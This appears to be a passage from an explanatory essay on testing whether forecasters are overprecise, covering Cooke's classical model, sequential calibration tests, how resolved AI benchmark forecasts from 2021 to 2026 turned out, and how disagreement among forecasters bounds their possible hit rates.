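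The scoring rule also matters when a record contains a few enormous misses. Suppose 90% of a forecaster's errors match her stated bell curves and the other 10% are six standard deviations out. The best factor for widening her intervals is 2.1 under the logarithmic score and 1.3 under the CRPS. Her forecasts need thicker tails to allow for occasional surprises, but she isn't generally overprecise, and doubling all her intervals would make most of them needlessly wide. When the two factors differ this much, an observer should look at the individual misses.

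### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known system for using such records when people must decide before the real answer is known. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets. Experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then pools the experts' distributions, weighting each expert by how well they did on the seed questions.

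Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the calculation. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If an expert answers M seed questions and the actual shares are s₁ to s₄, the analyst calculates

2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the four expected shares. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, the best possible split is 1, 4, 4 and 1, which scores 0.83. A split of 2, 3, 3 and 2 scores 0.10, and a split of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002.

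An information score measures how far an expert's distribution departs from an even spread over a range that covers all the experts' answers. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of a few, but in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst one's. The width of the distributions therefore makes a big difference in weight only between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

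Bad calibration is common. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found about the same share among 530 experts in later studies. But the score is crude with so few questions. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, two experts gave the same intervals on all ten questions and the same medians on six. On the other four, one expert's medians were exactly right, yet her calibration score was 0.39 and the other expert's was 0.83, because the formula counts a value equal to the median as falling below it.

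Cooke's model weights experts but doesn't adjust their answers. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers kept assuming that the method adjusts experts the way one adjusts an instrument. The lack of adjustment is a drawback when an expert is knowledgeable but overprecise. Suppose Oscar and Ruth each answer ten seed questions and get results typical of their hit rates. Their information scores are 2.5 and 0.5. Oscar's weight is then 0.0018 × 2.5 and Ruth's is 0.83 × 0.5, so Ruth counts for about 90 times as much as Oscar. Yet tripling the width of Oscar's intervals would have made him as good as Nadia. Stretching an expert's intervals seems better than reducing her weight when her errors are small and all her intervals are too narrow by a similar factor.

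#### Do the weights help on new questions?

Weights that fit the seed questions well may not help on others. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on questions that analysts did not use to set the weights. Cooke (2008) replied that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly. They do, but only in the long run and only with the cutoff.

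Colson and Cooke recount the dispute that followed. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The weighted combination beat an equally weighted one in 9 of 14 studies, and luck alone would produce a result at least that good about a fifth of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for the weights in 28 studies, then no significant difference in 40. Cooke objected that leaving out one question biases the test against his method. An expert who did badly on that question gains weight when the analyst removes it, so she has more influence on the prediction of the answer she got wrong.

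Colson and Cooke instead set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. The weighted combination did better than the equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49. These are strong results, but they were measured by the model's own score, the product of calibration and information. The weighted combinations were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, and did better overall because they were sharper. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues used a measure independent of the model and found that the weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions on new questions.

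Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were luck by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. If luck explained them, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better calibrated than others, at least within one sitting on one set of questions.

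The weights themselves are much less reliable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues set aside three questions in each of the 560 possible ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and seven of them received all the weight in some splits and none in others. Most of the evidence for the model also comes from its inventor, so the safest conclusion is that seed questions can identify very badly calibrated experts, but fine distinctions among the rest are mostly noise.

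Choosing the seed questions would be the main difficulty for AI timelines. Hanea and Nane want at least 15 for a typical study. They prefer predictions in the same field that will resolve soon, in exactly the same format as the questions of interest, because skill on one kind of question may not transfer to another. An analyst could easily find 15 benchmark questions that resolve within a year, but could not find even one about a decade-long transition.

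### How many questions it takes

Ten independent questions are enough to detect severe overprecision. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will contain seven or fewer of the ten true values about 7% of the time. If a forecaster's intervals are half as wide as they should be, each has a 59% chance of containing the true value, and seven or fewer will do so about 85% of the time. Flagging only six or fewer hits reduces false alarms to about 1% but catches the overprecise forecaster only 64% of the time. With twenty questions, flagging 15 or fewer hits gives a 4% false alarm rate and catches the overprecise forecaster 96% of the time.

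The stretching test gets more information from the same ten questions because it uses the size of each miss as well as whether it occurred. If errors are bell-shaped, flagging any factor above 1.31 gives the same 7% false alarm rate and catches the overprecise forecaster 93% of the time. With ten questions, a calibrated forecaster's factor will fall between 0.63 and 1.35 nine times in ten, and the factor of someone whose widths need doubling will fall between 1.3 and 2.7 equally often. An observer can therefore conclude that the second forecaster is overprecise, but can estimate only roughly by how much.

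Milder overprecision is much harder to find. Some of the professional economists' long-range forecasts had standard deviations too small by a factor of 1.4, so their 90% intervals would contain the outcome 76% of the time. The seven-hit rule with ten questions would catch such a forecaster only 44% of the time. A test with about 50 questions would catch her almost 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 6%.

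All these figures hold only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't, because a better training method or a shortage of chips affects scores on dozens of benchmarks in the same year. The thirty errors in the earlier example, which have a correlation of 0.3, are worth only about three independent ones as evidence of location error. They are better evidence about width, which is judged from the squares of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the squares have a correlation of only 0.3², or 0.09, so the thirty errors are worth 30/(1 + 29 × 0.09), or about eight independent ones, as evidence of overprecision. Adding more questions about the same period barely helps, since even a thousand would be worth only about eleven.

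Ignoring the correlation between questions also leads to false accusations. If an observer flags anyone with 24 or fewer hits out of thirty, a calibrated forecaster has a 7% chance of being flagged when the questions are independent and about a 14% chance when their correlation is 0.3. The chance rises because a large shock makes many of her intervals miss together.

Repeated forecasts cause a similar problem. If a panel forecasts one year ahead every quarter, consecutive forecasts share three quarters, so one surprise affects several errors. Gneiting and colleagues note that even an ideal forecaster's percentiles can be correlated in this case, between forecasts made up to three quarters apart. Three years of such forecasts provide twelve outcomes but only three non-overlapping years. To learn more about a forecaster's widths, an observer needs questions from more periods and from parts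 of AI that don't depend on the same events.

### Testing as results arrive

Results also arrive one at a time, which tempts observers to check after each. A standard calibration test is valid only if the observer fixes the number of questions in advance. An observer who checks the record every month and stops as soon as it looks bad will judge calibrated forecasters miscalibrated more often than he intended.

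*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to test calibration. These work like the winnings of someone betting against the forecaster. Suppose an observer starts with a stake of 1 and suspects that a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 59% of the time. He multiplies the stake by 0.59/0.9, or about 0.66, after each hit and by 0.41/0.1, or 4.1, after each miss. If the forecaster is calibrated, these multipliers average 1, so he expects no gain, and the chance that the stake will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. He can therefore check as often as he likes and reject the claim of calibration at the 5% level whenever the stake reaches 20.

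Six hits and four misses would raise the stake to about 22, just enough. The same record would have been stronger evidence if the number of questions had been fixed in advance, since a calibrated forecaster does that badly only about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker here because the test allows stopping at any moment. Arnold and colleagues simulated their own tests, which use the whole distribution, and found them about as powerful as existing ones.

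Shared shocks are still a problem for sequential tests. These tests multiply the evidence from successive forecasts, which is valid only if each forecast still had a 90% chance of being right given everything that had happened before. Overlapping forecasts don't meet that condition. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives a higher threshold for forecasts several steps ahead. For quarterly forecasts of the following year, the threshold is about 75 instead of 20.

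For questions that resolve together, the observer can average the multipliers, which is valid however strongly the outcomes are related. Suppose a forecaster answers ten AI questions each January, all of them resolve by December, and six of her 90% intervals contain the truth. The average multiplier for the year is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 4.1, or about 2, whereas multiplying them all would give 22. If every year had the same result, the stake would pass 20 only in the fifth year.

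## How resolved AI forecasts turned out

Forecasters have been giving probabilities for AI benchmark scores since 2021, and enough of the scores are now known to apply some of these tests to the forecasts. There is less evidence than the number of questions suggests, though. Organisers often publish only a group's median, which isn't enough to compute a hit rate, and one year of unexpectedly fast AI progress can make everyone wrong on several questions at once.

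### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 on each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested whether systems could recognise actions in videos, and objects in images altered to fool them.

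The forecasters badly underestimated first-year progress on the language benchmarks. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they answered. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were outside their credible intervals, far out in the upper tail. Video scores rose somewhat faster than they expected and image scores somewhat more slowly, but they had given both outcomes at least some probability.

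Part of this was bad luck, because Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind had also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought afterwards that there was about a 40% chance the limit had kept the MMLU result out of his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would have beaten his 95th percentile even without the limit. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record whom Steinhardt paid separately, faced no such limit. Their forecast was for 2026, four years after Minerva's result, and 50.3% was at about its 75th percentile.

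In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd, whose distributions were similar to his, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters answered a month later, when his forecast was already public. He warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing methods should give 74.2%. The MMLU result again fell far above their distribution. On MATH, he judged that they had beaten him, because their distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result.

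Two questions are too few to separate skill from luck, so Steinhardt also reviewed his published reasoning. He had expected the gain on MMLU to come from general improvements to language models, and it came from GPT-4, a larger model that nobody had tuned for the test. On MATH, he had said he could easily imagine a gain of about 14 points, and the gain was 19. He had named most of the right causes but forgotten that developers train larger models on more data. This kind of check suits AI forecasts well because identifying the right causes is evidence of knowledge even when there are too few outcomes to score.

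### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to many more people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and their forecasts froze on 31 October. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy. Four of the results on AI surprised the institute most:

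| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, the outcomes fell between the 80th and 98th percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions, and between the 57th and 91st of the experts'. Both groups underestimated the results, but the experts' forecasts would be unremarkable if the results hadn't all been above their median.

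If the four outcomes were independent, we can multiply their probabilities, and together they favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But progress in language models was behind all four, and if they amount to a single event, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

On MATH the experts were also the more precise group. Their median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, a smaller gap than the superforecasters', yet they gave the actual result more than twice as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is an example of a narrow forecast that rests on knowledge, though a mild one, because scores can't exceed 100% and a high median leaves little room above it. Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from recent news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, at about the time that Minerva reached 50%. Steinhardt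 suspected that the experts had heard about Minerva's result in time.

The same people overestimated progress in two climate technologies, though they underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the participants did not underestimate technology in general. Pooling their AI and climate forecasts in one percentile histogram would produce the misleading U-shape described earlier.

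Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse. Accuracy had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-run catastrophic risk.

Individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

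The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On such questions, a rule that always predicts no change scores very well until the first surprise, so a short record can make certainty look more justified than it is. Applied to MATH in late 2022, the same rule would have kept the forecast at about 50% indefinitely. The rules' success is poor evidence that people forecasting AI should trust them, but it shows how little the participants' judgement added on questions where nothing surprising happened.

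### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey that the website AI Digest ran at the start of 2025 provides better evidence about interval widths, because some respondents gave intervals as well as best guesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers of all 421 respondents. AI Digest had recruited most of them through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.

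The survey's five benchmarks cover open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), simple computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). The table's last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

| Question, end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Hit rate of 80% intervals |
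|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

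The respondents gave 906 valid intervals, and about 77.5% of them contained the result. If errors are bell-shaped, the intervals were only about 6% too narrow. The hit rate was 81% on the five benchmarks, almost exactly the 80% the respondents claimed, and 65% on the other two questions. Hit rates were much lower for people asked in the laboratory for 80% intervals in a single step (39%) and for finance chiefs forecasting the stock market (one in three).

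There are reasons to be cautious about the hit rate. Intervals were optional, and only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a usable one, probably the people most comfortable with probabilities. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the hit rate may be based on the earlier figure. Most importantly, all 906 intervals were forecasts of the same seven results, so they amount to seven observations.

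A simple model shows how much those seven results could affect the hit rates. It assumes that everyone's 80% intervals are equally wide, and that people's central estimates vary with a standard deviation 0.85 times the one each person states. If the result falls exactly at the centre of the crowd's estimates, 87% of the intervals will contain it, the same share as for SWE-Bench Verified. If it falls 1.1 of the stated standard deviations away, 58% will, the same share as for revenue. The gap between the survey's best and worst hit rates could therefore come entirely from how far each result fell from the crowd's centre, with no difference in how sure people were.

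AI Digest caused some of the error in the revenue forecast. It told respondents that the three companies' combined revenue rate was $4.7 billion, but the figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Measured in multiples, roughly half the miss came from the old figure, and the rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year.

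Results were above the median forecast on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, barely above it on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and below it on SWE-Bench Verified and public concern. Some respondents had lowered their Cybench forecasts because they thought companies wouldn't want to advertise a model's hacking skill. People with very short timelines sometimes expected too much progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo and one of his colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, and another colleague did worst on SWE-Bench Verified. All three had forecast faster progress than occurred.

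Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Answering 50% every time would have earned a slightly better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened.

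Such a record is little help in deciding whose timeline to believe. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later forecast benchmark scores about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to luck. That makes sense, because people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about how well those scores measure the ability to do a whole job.

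### Forecasts for 2026 and later

The LEAP panel will eventually provide a far better test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute scores each of a panelist's quartiles with a proper scoring rule. For the 25th percentile, the rule penalizes a guess that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. For questions that have already resolved, however, the institute's summaries mostly give panel medians, which can show whether forecasts were too high or too low but can't reveal overprecision.

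#### Coding and mathematics scores

One question concerns the time horizon, a measure devised by the testing organisation METR. It is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

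The experts' medians almost exactly match the old trend. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. One model achieved nearly all of that growth in under three weeks. If growth continues from there at the old pace, the horizon will end the year at more than six hours, nearly double the experts' median.

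The same experts gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030, although extending the trend from April would have put that in the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters said 2028. The experts therefore seem to have expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow sharply. That may prove right, but nothing so far supports it.

The question may be hard to settle. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest models couldn't do. By March, it was finding that its results depended increasingly on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons at 50% success by up to 20%. A forecaster whose quartiles for the end of 2026 are 10% apart is claiming more precision than the measurement has.

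The panel's experts did worse at forecasting scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, their median forecasts were a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, around the start of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

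One reader pointed out, though, that there were only fifteen hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the median expert expected about two. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and with several companies trying, a lucky run by at least one of them is more likely. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but on a test this small even a well-informed forecaster needs a wide interval. Some panelists had allowed for much higher scores, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

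Before panelists answered the FrontierMath question, they saw that the best score was 19% as of April 2025. By 1 January 2026, the first of the question's three dates, the best score had reached 40.7%. The median expert had forecast 75% for the last date, 1 January 2031. That would be a gain of 34 points in five years, after a gain of 22 points in less than nine months. Progress on a benchmark usually slows near the top, though 23% of the experts expected a smaller slowdown, with a score of at least 90%.

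Under this question's rules, the institute will have the leading models tested on the April 2025 version of the problems if Epoch AI replaces them. It may also adjust a score if developers turn out to have trained on the problems. These precautions are sensible, but they leave the outcome partly to judgement.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

In mid-2025 the panel gave probabilities that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040 and, according to Aigazine, 20% by 2030. One panelist later said in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question hadn't felt harder than the others, but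 that only forecasters' accuracy would show how hard it was.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong and Sotala had used this conjecture in 2012 as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

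The LEAP question still isn't settled. To resolve yes, it needs credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. Most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and that the result was unlikely without it. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) responded to Alpöge's announcement. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute holds that a formal check alone doesn't satisfy its rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The LEAP rules don't require Clay to pay out, and there is a year left before the first date, the end of 2027, so the answer will probably be yes. But a panelist who was right about the mathematics could still be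 scored wrong if the question's resolution conditions aren't met.

Taken alone, 20% was not a bad forecast, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. How early the proof came is more surprising than the proof itself. If the expert's 20% for the whole period from mid-2025 to the end of 2030 assumes the same chance each year, the chance of a proof by November 2026 was only about 5%.

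Other forecasters were no further off, although their questions had different terms. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put 31% on the years 2025 to 2029. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. By June 2026, its seventeen forecasters gave 26.5% to the years before 2030, with a median of December 2035 and an upper quartile of August 2045. They had spread their probability so widely that a result nine years ahead of their median still fell inside the earliest quarter of the distribution.

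#### One forecaster's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she gave AI an 80% chance of doing one task and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. She scored the predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), on 13 August, more than four months before the deadline.

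AI had finished two of the five likely tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably finished a third, making a simple video game. It had arguably done one of the five unlikely tasks, research good enough for a top mathematics journal, but was still far from organising a hundred-guest wedding.

If Cotra is calibrated, four of the likely tasks and one of the unlikely ones should be done by December, and the August count is on course for about that. She nevertheless judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities could be calibrated and that judgment could also be right, since an 80% forecast can still be sound when the expected date is off by a few months. She also warned that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which makes them easier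 for AI.

### One shared surprise, or too little width?

Most of the large misses on AI capabilities since 2021 have been underestimates. These may all stem from one mistake about the pace of progress in language models, which affected the forecasts for every test that such models take. But arguably the forecasters were uncertain about that pace, so their intervals should have been wide enough to cover it.

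The tournament's figures allow a rough version of the stretching test. Suppose that each group's forecast for each question was a bell curve on some suitable scale. The superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the actual one, which puts that score 1.3 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. The other three results were 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above the centres of their curves. Without moving the curves, the best stretching factor is about 1.5, which looks like overprecision. Moving all four curves up by 1.4 standard deviations fits the results much better, and the best factor then drops to about 0.4. That figure is imprecise with only four results, but once the curves are shifted, there is no sign that they were too narrow. For the domain experts, the factor is about 0.9 even without a shift.

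Whether the superforecasters' misses are alarming depends on how correlated the four questions were. If they were independent, a calibrated group would see results average at least 1.4 standard deviations from the centre of its forecasts only about once in 200 tries. If a single advance produced all four results, they amount to one miss of that size, which a calibrated group should make about one time in six.

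The AI Digest survey also supports the defender's case. Its respondents had seen the earlier surprises and expected fast progress. Their central estimates on benchmarks were roughly right, and their intervals were about the right width. But they were different people from the tournament's forecasters, and their questions looked only one year ahead, rather than two or three. The professional economists' forecasts were also sound up to about a year ahead and too narrow beyond that, so the shorter horizon may explain the survey's good result just as well as the better central estimates do.

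The critic's best evidence is that forecasters underestimated AI almost every year, which should not happen if each miss had only a one-in-six chance. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores in 2022 and again in 2023, despite a public warning. LEAP's experts underestimated AI on programming in December 2025, three months after the institute reported that forecasters had underestimated AI on other benchmarks.

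By 2021, there was already precedent for a jump like Minerva's. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting missing words, the best score had gone from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year. A forecaster who looked at how scores usually move on new benchmarks would have given more than a very small probability to a score of 50% on MATH, whatever her best guess.

The group results fit the defender's account better, though some individual results fit the critic's. Pooled forecasts are wider than most members' own, so the tournament's groups could look roughly calibrated even if many participants were overprecise. Lifland said his MATH forecast was too narrow even after he allowed for the effect of the form. The published medians are not enough to determine how common such overprecision was.

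The two diagnoses also lead to different corrections. Someone who learned from 2022 only to expect more progress could easily have overshot on SWE-Bench Verified in 2025, as several AI Futures forecasters did on at least one benchmark. If she had also widened her intervals, her forecasts would have been slightly less sharp that year, but she would have been better prepared for an error in either direction. This is a reason to make some of both corrections to a timeline distribution. If Marta's benchmark forecasts have mostly come true early, she should move her median for human-level AI somewhat earlier, but by less than the benchmarks alone suggest, because the survey found so little connection between people's skill at forecasting scores and their timelines. She should move her 75th percentile by less than her median, because the same record shows how wrong a whole field can be about its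 own pace.

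## What disagreement reveals before anything resolves

Forecasters who contradict each other can't all be right, so a group's answers can reveal overprecision before any question resolves. If ten people each name a different month for the arrival of human-level AI and all claim to be certain, at least nine of them are wrong. Real disagreements are milder, but an observer can still check whether people's forecasts are compatible. He can count how many of their intervals overlap, or he can compare the spread of their central estimates with the uncertainty that each person states. (Toby Ord uses expert disagreement differently, as a reason for broad timelines.)

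### The ceiling on hit rates

Suppose five people give 90% intervals for the year in which a robot will first do a certain job. Their intervals are 2027–2029, 2028–2031, 2030–2036, 2035–2045 and 2040–2060. No year lies in more than two of the five, so the group's hit rate can't exceed 40%, whatever happens. The hit-rate ceiling for a question is the largest share of the intervals that contain the same value. Over several questions, a group's average hit rate can't exceed the average of the questions' ceilings.

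In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited visitors to his website to answer about thirty questions. He had met many people with very confident opinions about AI, and he thought that five years earlier they would have been equally confident and completely wrong. Half of the questions asked for the probability of an event, and the other half asked for a range that the visitor was 90% sure would contain the answer. He promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions had held up. Disagreement between the ranges could reveal overprecision much sooner. If no single value lay in more than half of the 90% ranges for a question, at most half of them could contain the answer, which is at least 40 points below the stated confidence.

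One such question would not prove that the group is overprecise. Calibrated forecasters' 90% intervals miss a tenth of the time on average, and the misses can bunch together. In an extreme case, half the group misses on one question in five and nobody misses on the rest. A calibrated group that answered about fifteen range questions could therefore have a hit rate of only 50% on three of them, and an observer who looks for the worst question will find one of those three. The average ceiling over all fifteen would be much better evidence, because if it is below 90%, the group's hit rate on the whole survey must be too. Low ceilings would not be surprising in Carlini's survey, because he asked for ranges directly, the method that produced the lowest hit rates in the laboratory.

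Disagreement limits how many forecasts can be right, and that limit has to be compared with the confidence the forecasters claimed. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's 50% intervals for the arrival of an Automated Coder overlapped for only a few months of 2028. If it arrives at any other time, at least one forecaster will have missed. But two 50% intervals should produce one hit between them on average, so this disagreement isn't evidence against either forecaster. It would have been if they had given 90% intervals.

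The ceiling on hit rates depends on how much people's estimates vary relative to the width of their stated distributions. Suppose everyone's distribution is a bell curve of the same width, and the centres of these curves also follow a bell curve. If the centres vary as much as each person's own distribution does, the ceiling for 90% intervals is exactly 90%. It falls to 50% when the standard deviation of the centres is about 2.4 times the one each person states. In the AI Digest survey, the hit rates suggested that people's estimates varied about 0.85 times as much as each person's stated distribution. That would put the ceiling for their 80% intervals at 87%, so their answers were compatible with calibration before any result came in.

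The ceiling on how many forecasters' intervals can contain the result assumes that the result will land where the most intervals overlap. This is the best case for the forecasters, so the ceiling detects only severe overprecision. Comparing variances can detect milder cases.

### The variance test

The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean, or the square of its standard deviation. Let x be the outcome, mᵢ the mean of one member's distribution, and M the average of all the members' means. Then, for any group and any outcome,

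average of (x − mᵢ)² = (x − M)² + average of (mᵢ − M)²

Each member's error, x − mᵢ, equals (x − M) + (M − mᵢ), where x is the outcome, mᵢ is the member's forecast and M is the group's average forecast. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the members' distances above M add up to the same total as their distances below it. The group's average squared error therefore equals the squared error of its average forecast plus the disagreement among its members, measured as their average squared distance from M.

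For example, suppose three people's mean forecasts for the arrival of some AI system are 2030, 2036 and 2045, and it arrives in 2034. Their errors are 4, 2 and 11 years, so the average squared error is 47. The average forecast, 2037, is off by 3 years, which accounts for 9 of the 47. The three forecasts are 7, 1 and 8 years from 2037, so their disagreement, the average squared distance, is the other 38.

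If a forecaster is calibrated, her stated variance equals her squared error on average over many questions. For a calibrated group, then,

average stated variance = average squared error of M + average disagreement

A squared error can't be negative, so disagreement can't exceed stated variance. If an analyst pools the forecasts by averaging their probabilities, the pooled variance is the stated variance plus the disagreement. So disagreement is at most half of the pooled variance, and it reaches half only if the group's average forecast is exactly right every time.

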